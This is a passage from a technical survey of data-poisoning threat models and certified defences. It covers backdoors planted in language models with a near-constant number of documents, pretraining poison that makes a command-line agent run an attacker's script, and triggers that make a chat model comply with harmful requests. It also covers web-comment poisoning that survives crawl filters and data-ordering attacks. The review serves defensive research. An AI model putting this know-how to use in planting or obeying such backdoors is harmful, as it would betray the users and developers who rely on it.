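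Each certificate applies to one test input. The next message might split the models 26 to 24, and one or two edits could then change the result. Certified accuracy is also calculated as if the attacker could spend the whole budget separately on each test input, although in practice the attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all of them. It is therefore a valid lower bound on accuracy under a single poisoned dataset, but it can be too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) computes collective certificates, which bound the damage that a single poisoned dataset can do to a whole test set.

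A certificate covers only the edits in its threat model. A certificate against label changes guarantees nothing if the attacker alters images. Reordering the dataset does not affect Levine and Feizi's learner, because it sorts the examples before training, but some other certificates assume a fixed order.

An attack may or may not exist beyond the certified budget. The limit of 9 or 10 edits assumes that a single edit can always reverse a model's vote, but many models' votes take more than one edit to reverse.

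### Hiding small changes with noise

Partition voting, like total variation distance, counts a small edit to an example the same as a large one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate budgets for the number of altered training examples, the change to each input, the change to each label and the change to the test input. The attacker may not insert or delete examples. The paper certifies a region of budget combinations rather than a single number, because a smaller limit on one kind of change can allow a larger limit on another.

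Their learner trains many models, each on a random subsample with noise added to the inputs and, optionally, to the labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has altered 50 of 10,000 training examples and that each model draws 100 examples with replacement. About 61% of the subsamples contain no altered example, so the attack can change at most 39% of the votes, which is enough to overturn a vote of 70% to 30%.

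Now let the attacker move each altered input by at most a distance σ, and let the learner add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. For a subsample with s altered examples, the total variation distance between its noisy versions before and after the attack is at most

2Φ(√s/2) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 0.38 for one altered example. Averaged over all subsamples, the distance is about 0.16, so the attack can shift at most 16% of the votes. The leading class keeps more than 53%, and the prediction is certified. The catch is that noise also makes the models less accurate, so the vote may no longer be as clear as 70% to 30%.

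In their MNIST experiments, the extra limit helps substantially if each altered image moves by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white on a 0-to-1 scale. At a distance of 2, the certificate is hardly better than with unlimited changes. Their main comparisons on CIFAR-10 use a limit of 0.5, whereas changing every colour value by 16, as in *Witches' Brew*, moves an image by about 3.5 on the same scale. Limiting the attacker to changes of that size would probably do little to strengthen a certificate of this kind.

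The method also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They estimate the vote shares from these models, so they allow a 0.1% chance of error.

### Models that take more than one edit to change

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one changed label reverses a model's vote. They compute how many label changes it takes to make each model vote for each class. They then find the fewest label changes that alter the overall result, which is a version of the knapsack problem that can be solved in polynomial time. In the example of 50 models, suppose that each model's vote takes three label changes to reverse. The attacker has to reverse 10 or 11 votes, depending on the tie rule, so the overall result is safe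 against 29 or 32 label changes instead of 9 or 10.

Computing those numbers for an ordinary neural network is hard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mostly use networks of infinite width, for which training is equivalent to a simpler method based on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel Q. With two classes and sufficiently strong regularisation, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

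Σ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ),

where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, starting with the largest.

On CIFAR-10, one set of heavily regularised models tolerates a median of 219 label changes when the training data are split into 10 parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong certificates don't require many parts. That seems right for these models, but 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with 1,000 parts and different models. (The medians are defined slightly differently, since the newer one leaves out misclassified images.) A single model trained on all the data can certify some test images against 1,000 label changes, whereas a vote among 1,000 models that treats each as a black box can't certify any beyond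 500.

For a network of finite width, the certificate is only approximate. The difference between the network's output and that of its infinite-width version shrinks roughly as 1/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer.

### Exact certification by mixed-integer programming

A certificate is exact if it gives the true worst case over T(D) rather than a bound on it. Sabanayagam and colleagues obtained the first exact poisoning certificates for neural networks, though again only for very wide networks and label changes. They replaced the inner training problem with the equations that any solution to it must satisfy. This turned the two-level problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no decisions. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the method is practical only up to a few hundred training examples.

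Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead encode an actual training run. They consider two threat models: arbitrary replacement of up to k examples, and bounded changes to the inputs and labels of up to k examples. The bounded model becomes a clean-label attack if the label budget is zero and a label attack if the input budget is zero. Their program has three groups of constraints:

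1. A binary variable sᵢ records whether the attacker has modified example i, and the sum of all sᵢ may not exceed k.
2. Further equations reproduce every step of gradient descent, from the model's predictions to the updated parameters.
3. A last group applies the final model to the test data and computes the attacker's objective.

The solver searches for good attacks while it lowers an upper bound on the damage that any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals the bound, that attack is provably optimal. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

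The method assumes a fixed initialisation and batch order, and that every poisoned example replaces the original in the same batches. The certificate therefore holds for one random seed, and retraining the model with another seed would require a new proof.

Sosnin and colleagues formulate the program for networks with several layers, but their experiments use a single linear layer. They allowed one hour per problem on three small datasets:

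| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes of flowers | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples arbitrarily |
| Diabetes, a measure of disease progression | 320 | 10 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 each |
| Halfmoons, two artificial classes | 100 | 2, expanded to 9 | Change labels |

The Iris experiments mainly tested ways of speeding up the solver. On the diabetes data, the optimal attack makes the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality only for up to 5 label changes. The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of labels changed. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose 4 labels out of 100, 75 million to choose 5, and 1.2 billion to choose 6.

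Faster methods are not exact. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the parameters that training could reach under any permitted edit, and carries these bounds from one training step to the next. The bounds are valid but can become too loose to be useful. In all the experiments of Sosnin and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind certified an accuracy of 0%. Exact certification can be used to check how loose other methods are, but it is still far from handling the networks that people use.

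### Label changes and linear classifiers

Gupta and colleagues handle much larger datasets in their work on linear classifiers, but they answer a different question. They define a dataset's robustness for a given target as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and assigns the target the attacker's chosen class. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they compute lower and upper bounds on it.

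Splitting the data, solving a mixed-integer program for each part and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the minimum number of label changes needed, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset also works within each part. For the upper bound, many copies of the target are added with the wanted label, and a linear classifier is trained on the enlarged dataset. The number of original examples it misclassifies is an upper bound because changing their labels makes the classifier fit the data perfectly.

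Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranges from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. The lower bounds are much weaker. In a set of 80,136 census records, the upper bound averages 2,542 label changes and the lower bound 87, and for most targets the lower bound is zero.

Neither bound determines what a particular learner will do. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels behind the upper bound and retrained, the target received the wanted class almost every time on a collection of tweets but only 17% of the time on handwritten digits. The lower bound isn't a certificate for the trained classifier either. For the 100 messages, a linear rule that calls linked mail legitimate can fit all the labels only after at least 50 changes, which make every message legitimate. The filter that counts labels gives way after 21, because it doesn't need to fit every label. (Gupta and colleagues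 exclude targets whose inputs already occur in the training data, but the same gap can arise whenever no linear rule fits the clean data perfectly.)

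## Backdoors and attacks that need only a few samples

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. A single risk can't measure both behaviors, so the definition uses two test distributions. Here t(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and y* is the answer the attacker wants.

- Clean inputs follow P, and the model's risk on them is R(f), as before.
- Triggered inputs have the distribution of t(x) when x follows P. The attack success rate is the probability that f(t(x)) = y*.

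The attack works if the success rate is close to 1 while R(f) stays close to the risk of a model trained on clean data. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A classifier that always answers y* has a success rate of 1, and a clean model meets the condition on R(f). Careful experimenters also measure a clean model's success rate, because a trigger that hides most of an image causes errors even without poisoning.

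Mozafari and colleagues model backdoored training data as the mixture (1 − η)P + ηκP, where κP is the triggered distribution. Only a share η of the training data carries the trigger, but the attacker can put the trigger on every input at test time.

### A kind of message that clean mail never contains

Suppose the spam filter also checks for a code, a string of characters that no clean message contains. Messages with the code form a third group, whether or not they have a link. The filter blocks messages from any group that does not appear in its training data.

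| | Legitimate | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Link | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Code | 0 | 0 |

A spammer adds one training message that contains the code and is labeled legitimate. The third group now has one message labeled legitimate and none labeled spam, so the filter lets through all spam that contains the code. The attack success rate goes from 0 to 1, and the clean error stays at 0.10. With a million clean messages, the poison is about a millionth of the training set.

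The earlier formula for Huber contamination, g/(1 + g), gives the same answer. The gap g between the two labels is 0 here, so any positive ε is enough, provided a poisoned message appears in the sample. With ε = 3/n, the probability that at least one appears is about 0.95, however large n is. An adversary who can only delete messages or change labels can't plant this backdoor at any budget, because neither kind of edit produces a message with the code.

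The result changes if clean mail sometimes contains the code. The table compares the number of messages the spammer must add when the sample matches P exactly.

| Clean messages | Code never occurs | Code occurs in 1 of 100,000 messages, always spam | Earlier attack on "link" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 40,001 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 101 | 4,000,001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 10,001 | 400,000,001 |

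Even a rare code makes the required number grow in proportion to the dataset, although the share stays tiny.

### Bounds on clean error

The attack is consistent with the earlier bounds on the unavoidable error under a given poisoning budget, because those bounds average over P. Messages with the code have probability zero under P, so the filter can classify them in any way without changing its clean error. The bounds for targeted poisoning limit only the share of clean test points that an attacker can affect, and that share may be tiny even if every triggered message gets through the filter.

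A low clean error limits the error on triggered inputs if such inputs are common enough under P. If every event is at most w times as likely among triggered inputs as among clean ones, a classifier with clean error e errs on at most a fraction w × e of triggered inputs. Suppose one clean message in 100,000 contains the code, and triggered spam has the same distribution as those messages. Then w is 100,000, and the bound is informative only if the clean error is below 0.00001. If the code never occurs in clean messages, w is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

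### One poisoned point in a linear model

The filter keeps separate counts for each group, so the poison never interacts with clean mail. Most models use the same parameters for all inputs, which makes it less obvious that one example can plant a backdoor in them. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example is enough. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set or the exact clean distribution. This paper assumes that the attacker knows only the number of training points n, the learning algorithm and its settings, a bound R on the length of clean inputs, and a bound B on the size of the model's outputs.

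Their theorem for linear classifiers concerns a learner that minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

over n clean points and one poisoned point xₚ with label +1. The first term keeps the weights f small, and C sets how much the training errors count. Let r be the length of xₚ, and suppose that the cosine of the angle between xₚ and any clean input lies between −τ and τ. If

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

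then the trained classifier assigns +1 to x + Bxₚ for every clean input x. Adding Bxₚ is the trigger. The direction of xₚ is random and independent of the clean data. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most inputs, so the theorem holds with high probability for a small τ.

The proof is by contradiction. At the minimum, f equals C times a weighted sum of the training points, with each point multiplied by its label and each weight between 0 and 1. If f·xₚ were below 1, the poisoned point would have the full weight of 1. Taking the product with xₚ would then give

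f·xₚ ≥ C(r² − nτRr),

because each clean point can subtract at most τRr. The condition on r makes the right-hand side greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption. So f·xₚ is at least 1, and adding Bxₚ to an input raises its score by at least B. No clean score is below −B, so no triggered score is below 0, and the classifier counts a score of 0 or more as +1.

The poisoned point may have to be very long. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels and 99% confidence, τ is about 0.16, so the formula requires a point about 160 times as long as the bound R on clean inputs. The required length also grows with the dataset size n. A transport budget accounts for this length, unlike a budget that only counts examples. The change averages about τR per example, however large the dataset.

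The length does not depend on n if the attacker knows a direction that clean data do not use, such as a pixel that is black in every image. Then τ is 0, and r > 1/√C is enough. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the backdoor has no effect on clean inputs in this case. The function f is the sum of a part g perpendicular to the unused direction and a part h along it, and the penalty splits in the same way, since ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖². The clean losses depend only on g and the poisoned point's loss only on h, so the learner solves two separate problems and finds the same g as it would without the attack. When Peinemann and colleagues tested this by adding a feature that was zero in all clean data, the clean and poisoned models' predictions on 100 test points agreed to two decimal places.

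If clean data do use the direction, the two parts interact. For this case, Peinemann and colleagues bound the clean risk of a model trained on n draws from (1 − 1/n)P + (1/n)Q, where Q is the poisoned point. Risk here means the expected discrepancy from the best possible predictor. The best predictors for P and for the mixture differ only at the poisoned point, and the risk on the mixture includes the clean risk with weight 1 − 1/n. Hence

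clean risk ≤ risk on the mixture / (1 − 1/n).

The factor is 1.001 for n = 1,000 and exceeds 1 by an amount of order 1/n. However, both risks are measured on the poisoned model, so the bound guarantees a low clean risk only if the learner does well on the mixture. The bound also assumes independent draws, so the training set may contain no poison, whereas the backdoor theorem assumes that the poisoned point is present.

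### ReLU networks and weak triggers

The second main result covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It needs more assumptions, namely that the layers are very wide and have no constant terms, and that training keeps the weights close to their random starting values. If the poisoned point is a long enough vector, the network's output on it eventually exceeds 1 − φ, for any chosen φ between 0 and 1.

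The trigger works because these networks scale with their input: f(αz) = αf(z) for any positive α. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance near xₚ. For a large enough α,

f(x + αxₚ) = αf(xₚ + x/α) ≥ α(1 − φ) − LR,

which is positive once α exceeds LR/(1 − φ). Constant terms would break the first equality, and most networks in use have them or something similar.

In experiments with linear classifiers and networks with three or five hidden layers on five classification datasets, one poisoned example gave a success rate of 100%, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reduced to classifying images as vehicles or animals, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean image, so the theorem requires a point much longer than the attack needed there. The trigger was still about four times as long as the longest clean image. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately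 leave open whether a filter for unusual data would catch such points.

A backdoor attack with a weak trigger can fail even when a large share of the training data is poisoned. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports results on artificial data for a small nonlinear model that learns its own features. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate was 10% at trigger strength 1 and 92% at strength 5. For a linear model, the rates were 12% and 74%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% or 93% throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed whether the attack had worked.

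Poisoning a larger share of the training data can weaken a backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, in models trained with squared error, a larger poisoned share aligns the learned weights more closely with the trigger when the trigger is weak, but can reduce that alignment when the trigger is strong.

### The same 250 documents at every model size

Earlier experiments on language models usually let the attacker poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same share means more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough as models grow.

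They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds.

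Souly and colleagues designed the backdoor to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They measured the perplexity of the model's continuations (higher perplexity means less predictable text) and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. By comparison, 0.1% of the largest dataset would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

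"Near-constant" is approximate, because the experiments tried only three counts of poisoned documents. The minimum could have risen from just over 100 documents for the smallest model to nearly 250 for the largest without changing these results. Even then, it would have grown by a factor of less than 2.5 while the standard dataset grew more than twentyfold. The learning curves also support a stable threshold, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

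A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway checkpoint of its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples seen. When poisoned batches contained a high proportion of poison, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

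The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate changed little when the harmless clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave similar results.

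The design of the fine-tuning data limits how far this result extends. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are the clean examples most similar to the poison. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data hardly dilute the attack, but it doesn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

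Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survive realistic safety training. They add that they studied only a few simple behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more data.

Attacks that need only a fixed number of poisoned documents are also hard to certify against. With partition voting, certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 separately trained models. For the largest dataset, each model would train on about half a billion tokens instead of 260 billion.

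### Harder behaviours need more than a small count

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address two of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then applied clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens.

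One trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary file paths containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which the agent misbehaved, and the rest stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose.

These results are for the 4-billion-parameter agent with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. An attack on a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command.

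| Trigger | Imitated conversations | Statements in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | 3.2% | 92.7% |

The budget is the same in all four cells, but the success rate ranges from 0% to over 90%. So neither the share nor the number of poisoned documents can predict success unless the threat model also specifies the behaviour, the trigger and the form of the poison. The file-path backdoor also worked on paths that appeared in no poisoned document. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

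Hu and colleagues then lowered the budget for the rare string, using prose statements and a single training run at each level. The success rate fell from 20.0% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose slightly to 1.4% at 0.0005%, which they attribute to chance. The lowest budget was still 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The comparison is rough, because the documents were much shorter and the backdoor had to survive further training, but it suggests that the figure of 250 applies to simple behaviours and not to backdoors in general.

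Hu and colleagues agree with Souly and colleagues that larger models are no harder to poison. With the file-path trigger and prose statements, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. But all three were trained on the same amount of clean text, so this comparison doesn't show how the number of poisoned documents required changes with dataset size.

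### Targets that belong to the clean distribution

An attacker who can't alter the test input can't use a trigger. The target is then an ordinary point of P, and clean examples similar to it counteract the attack. Xu and colleagues found that their attacks on CIFAR-10 always succeeded on some targets and rarely on others, and they ran later experiments to find out why.

They scored each test image by how often clean models classified it correctly, averaged over 100 training runs and all 40 passes through the data in each run. From each of the ten classes, they took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images. They attacked each image towards all nine other classes from eight random starting points, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For planes, the average success rate was 47.28% for the high-scoring images and 93.83% for the low-scoring ones. The second figure may include attacks that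 needed no poison, because the clean model already put the image in the target class for 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and target class.

A generous budget hides much of the variation. For dogs, a class that is easy to attack, the difference appears as the budget shrinks:

| Share poisoned | Poisoned images | Success, high scores | Success, low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
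| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

An attack's success also depends on which class the attacker wants the model to predict. With a 1% budget, attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time for the hardest class and 93% for the easiest.

These scores are better at separating extremes than at predicting single cases. Among 200 randomly chosen images of one class, the correlation between score and success was only −0.144 for the main attack and −0.511 for another. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, and in one test the high-scoring images were the easier targets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poorly fitted models. A model's confidence at the end of training could not replace the scores, because it was close to 100% for both easy and hard targets.

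### Counts, shares and nearby clean data

The best measure of an attacker's budget depends on how much clean data counteracts the attack. When the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, all of P counteracts the attack, so the natural measure is the poisoned share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different poisoned shares ε and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matched models trained on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, although C and a changed with model size and training time.

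Standard theory predicts an exponent of a = 2. If the loss is smooth, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by order ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only by order ε². Halder and colleagues found non-integer exponents and propose that rare, extreme values in the data cause them. Either way, the damage shrinks with the share, so a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general harm as the dataset grows.

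For a trigger that clean data don't contain, the number of poisoned samples is more informative than their share of the dataset. Using the share would imply that a larger dataset offers protection, which experiments by Souly and colleagues contradict. But the number applies only to a particular behaviour and training procedure, and it doesn't describe some attacks at all.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model bring up a chosen subject. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples (40% in both sets) rather than their number. This is probably because the clean examples also teach the model how to answer ordinary prompts, which directly counteracts the poison.

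Clean data can also help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), diluting the poisoned examples with clean ones could strengthen a backdoor that makes a model answer in German. One experiment used 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. A single pass over a large dataset and ten passes over a small one had similar effects when the number of training steps was the same. The clean examples were number sequences, and replacing all of them with general instructions reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. A threat model for fine-tuning may therefore have to specify the number of training steps and the type of clean data, as well as the poisoning budget.

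If the target is an ordinary input, or a trigger that clean data sometimes contain, the amount of clean data near it best indicates how many poisoned samples the attack needs. For the spam filter, the attack needs one message if the target's group is empty. Otherwise, the number needed grows with the difference between how many messages in the group carry each label.

A neural network has no such groups, so "near" has to mean near in the features the network learns, which can change during training. Xu and colleagues' score is a rough substitute that can be computed without running an attack, but it requires many training runs on clean data and failed on TinyImageNet.

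## Attacks through data collection, training order and the choice of model

A budget on the training data rests on three assumptions, each of which is false for some attacks: that the attacker can put examples into the data, that the order of the examples doesn't matter, and that their content alone determines the harm.

### Text that has to survive a pipeline

Someone who wants to poison a language model rarely has access to its training data. They can publish text on the web, but the model's developers decide which pages to crawl and which to keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text reaches the training data when an attacker posts comments on other people's websites. The paper assumes that the attacker has the same access as an ordinary web user and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit,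 but can test text on publicly released filters before posting it.

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build training sets. They replaced real comments in archived pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live sites. They then processed the pages with the open tools used to build Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

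| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the comments were on different pages. Poisoning through advertisements failed completely because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include the advertisements' content.

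Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker has to try about 186,000 random pages to get that many into the corpus, and most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who looks for comment sections first needs only about 6,300 comments. Both figures may be too low, because Graf and colleagues counted any page with recognisable comment software, even though the site may require a login or block automated posts. They also tested only one filtering pipeline.

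The figure of 250 may not apply to this route either. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, such rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind known to work in small numbers, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of false claims by training models on web text that contained praise for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives results for their smallest and largest models, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

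| Model | No poison | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million, after tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion, before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

If 0.13% of documents contain a poisoned comment and a document averages 1,000 words, the poison makes up about 0.005% of the text, which is between the two lowest rates in the table. The larger model clearly learns the claim at those rates, but after tuning the shift is only 2 or 3 points, measured on 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies. Comments can therefore reach a training set and change a model, but these experiments give little evidence that the change remains in a finished assistant.

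### The pipeline as a chain of kernels

Let W be the distribution of web pages before the attack. A publishing kernel adds the attacker's comment to some pages. A crawling kernel turns a page into plain text or skips it, and a filtering kernel keeps or rejects the text. Skipping and rejecting are forms of selection, which a Markov kernel can't express as it stands. Blanc and Valiant's empty symbol ∅ helps here, because the kernels can turn every skipped or rejected page into ∅. The chain then produces the distribution

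μ = κ_filter κ_crawl κ_publish W,

and the training distribution is the part of μ that isn't empty:

P̃(A) = μ(A) / (1 − μ(∅)), for any set A of documents.

The clean distribution P arises in the same way, but without the publishing kernel. The process isn't a chain of Markov kernels because the division depends on how much of the web survives filtering. Selection can also increase total variation distance, which a Markov kernel can't. Suppose 0.1% of crawled pages contain poison, and the filters keep half of those pages but only 5% of the others. The poisoned share of the training data is then about 1%, ten times the share in the crawl.

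A threat model for this attacker needs a limit on how much more likely the pipeline is to keep poisoned pages than other pages. If a share ε of pages contains poison and those pages are at most r times as likely to survive as the rest, with r at least 1, the poisoned share of the training data is at most rε. The earlier theorems for oblivious adversaries then apply with rε as the budget. However, r is hard to measure. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with the substituted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments. But their attacker hadn't tuned the text to the filters, and one who did could raise r.

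The formula also shows why 0.13%, a share of crawled pages, is hard to compare with shares of a finished corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But if the filters reject most of the web, poison on 0.13% of crawled pages makes up much more than 0.13% of what remains. The 0.13% figure also assumes that the attacker comments on every page that allows it.

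Deduplication needs a different formal representation, because whether a document stays depends on which others are present. A kernel on whole datasets can represent this, but results that assume independent examples no longer apply. Even without deduplication, the attacker's successes depend on one another. For example, a developer who strips comments from all pages, a defence Graf and colleagues suggest, removes all the poison at once.

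### The same data in a different order

A spam filter that counts labels gives the same result whatever the order of its training examples. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. The order can affect the result because each batch acts on parameters that earlier batches have changed.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and trains on two examples with target values 0 and 1. Each step moves θ halfway towards the current target. If the 0 comes first, θ stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. If the 1 comes first, θ moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. With 50 examples of each kind, training on all the zeros first leaves θ close to 1, and training on all the ones first leaves it close to 0.

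In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) located this effect in the expansion of one pass over N batches. With step size a and batch losses L₁, …, L_N, the final parameters are approximately

θ₁ − a Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁).

The first sum is the same in every order. The second depends on the order because it multiplies the curvature of each batch's loss by the gradients of the batches before it. In the example with two targets, a is 0.5, and this term is 0 if the learner trains on 0 first and −0.25 if it trains on 1 first.

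The attacker controls the software or hardware that delivers data to the model. During the first pass, it records the examples and trains a substitute model. It then sorts the data by the substitute's loss, without needing access to the real model. The attacker can rearrange whole batches or move examples between batches, and either way the model still trains on each example once per pass. The table gives test accuracy across four sorting rules.

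| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News (news articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Rearranging whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Moving examples between batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

Moving examples between batches does more damage because it makes the batches unrepresentative. The figures come from the best point in each run. For this attack, that was the first pass, when the attacker was still only recording. In almost all later passes, the image models did no better than guessing.

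These results depend on the training settings. The order term grows with the square of the step size, and Shumailov and colleagues note that the attack needs a large enough one. They trained their CIFAR-10 models using the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) found that putting a chosen set of examples first caused only a modest loss of accuracy, and all the attacked models kept improving. By contrast, *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes a task on which two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy and random order to 0.30%, with the same data and computation. That experiment involved no attacker, but it suggests that order can determine whether a model learns a task at all.

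Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only natural examples. Their attacker computes the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce and looks for clean examples with nearly the same gradient. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model and 68% if it couldn't, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. The attacker repeats some examples and omits others, so this attack changes more than the order of the data. A record of which examples the model used would reveal it.

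If the attacker only reorders the data, the corrupted dataset contains the same examples as the clean one. Total variation distance and the number of edits are both zero, so every budget considered so far permits the attack, even when set to zero. A kernel on sequences can represent this attack, and a natural budget would limit how many examples change position. Without such a limit, a certificate would have to cover every order, and for 60,000 examples the number of orders has more than 260,000 digits.

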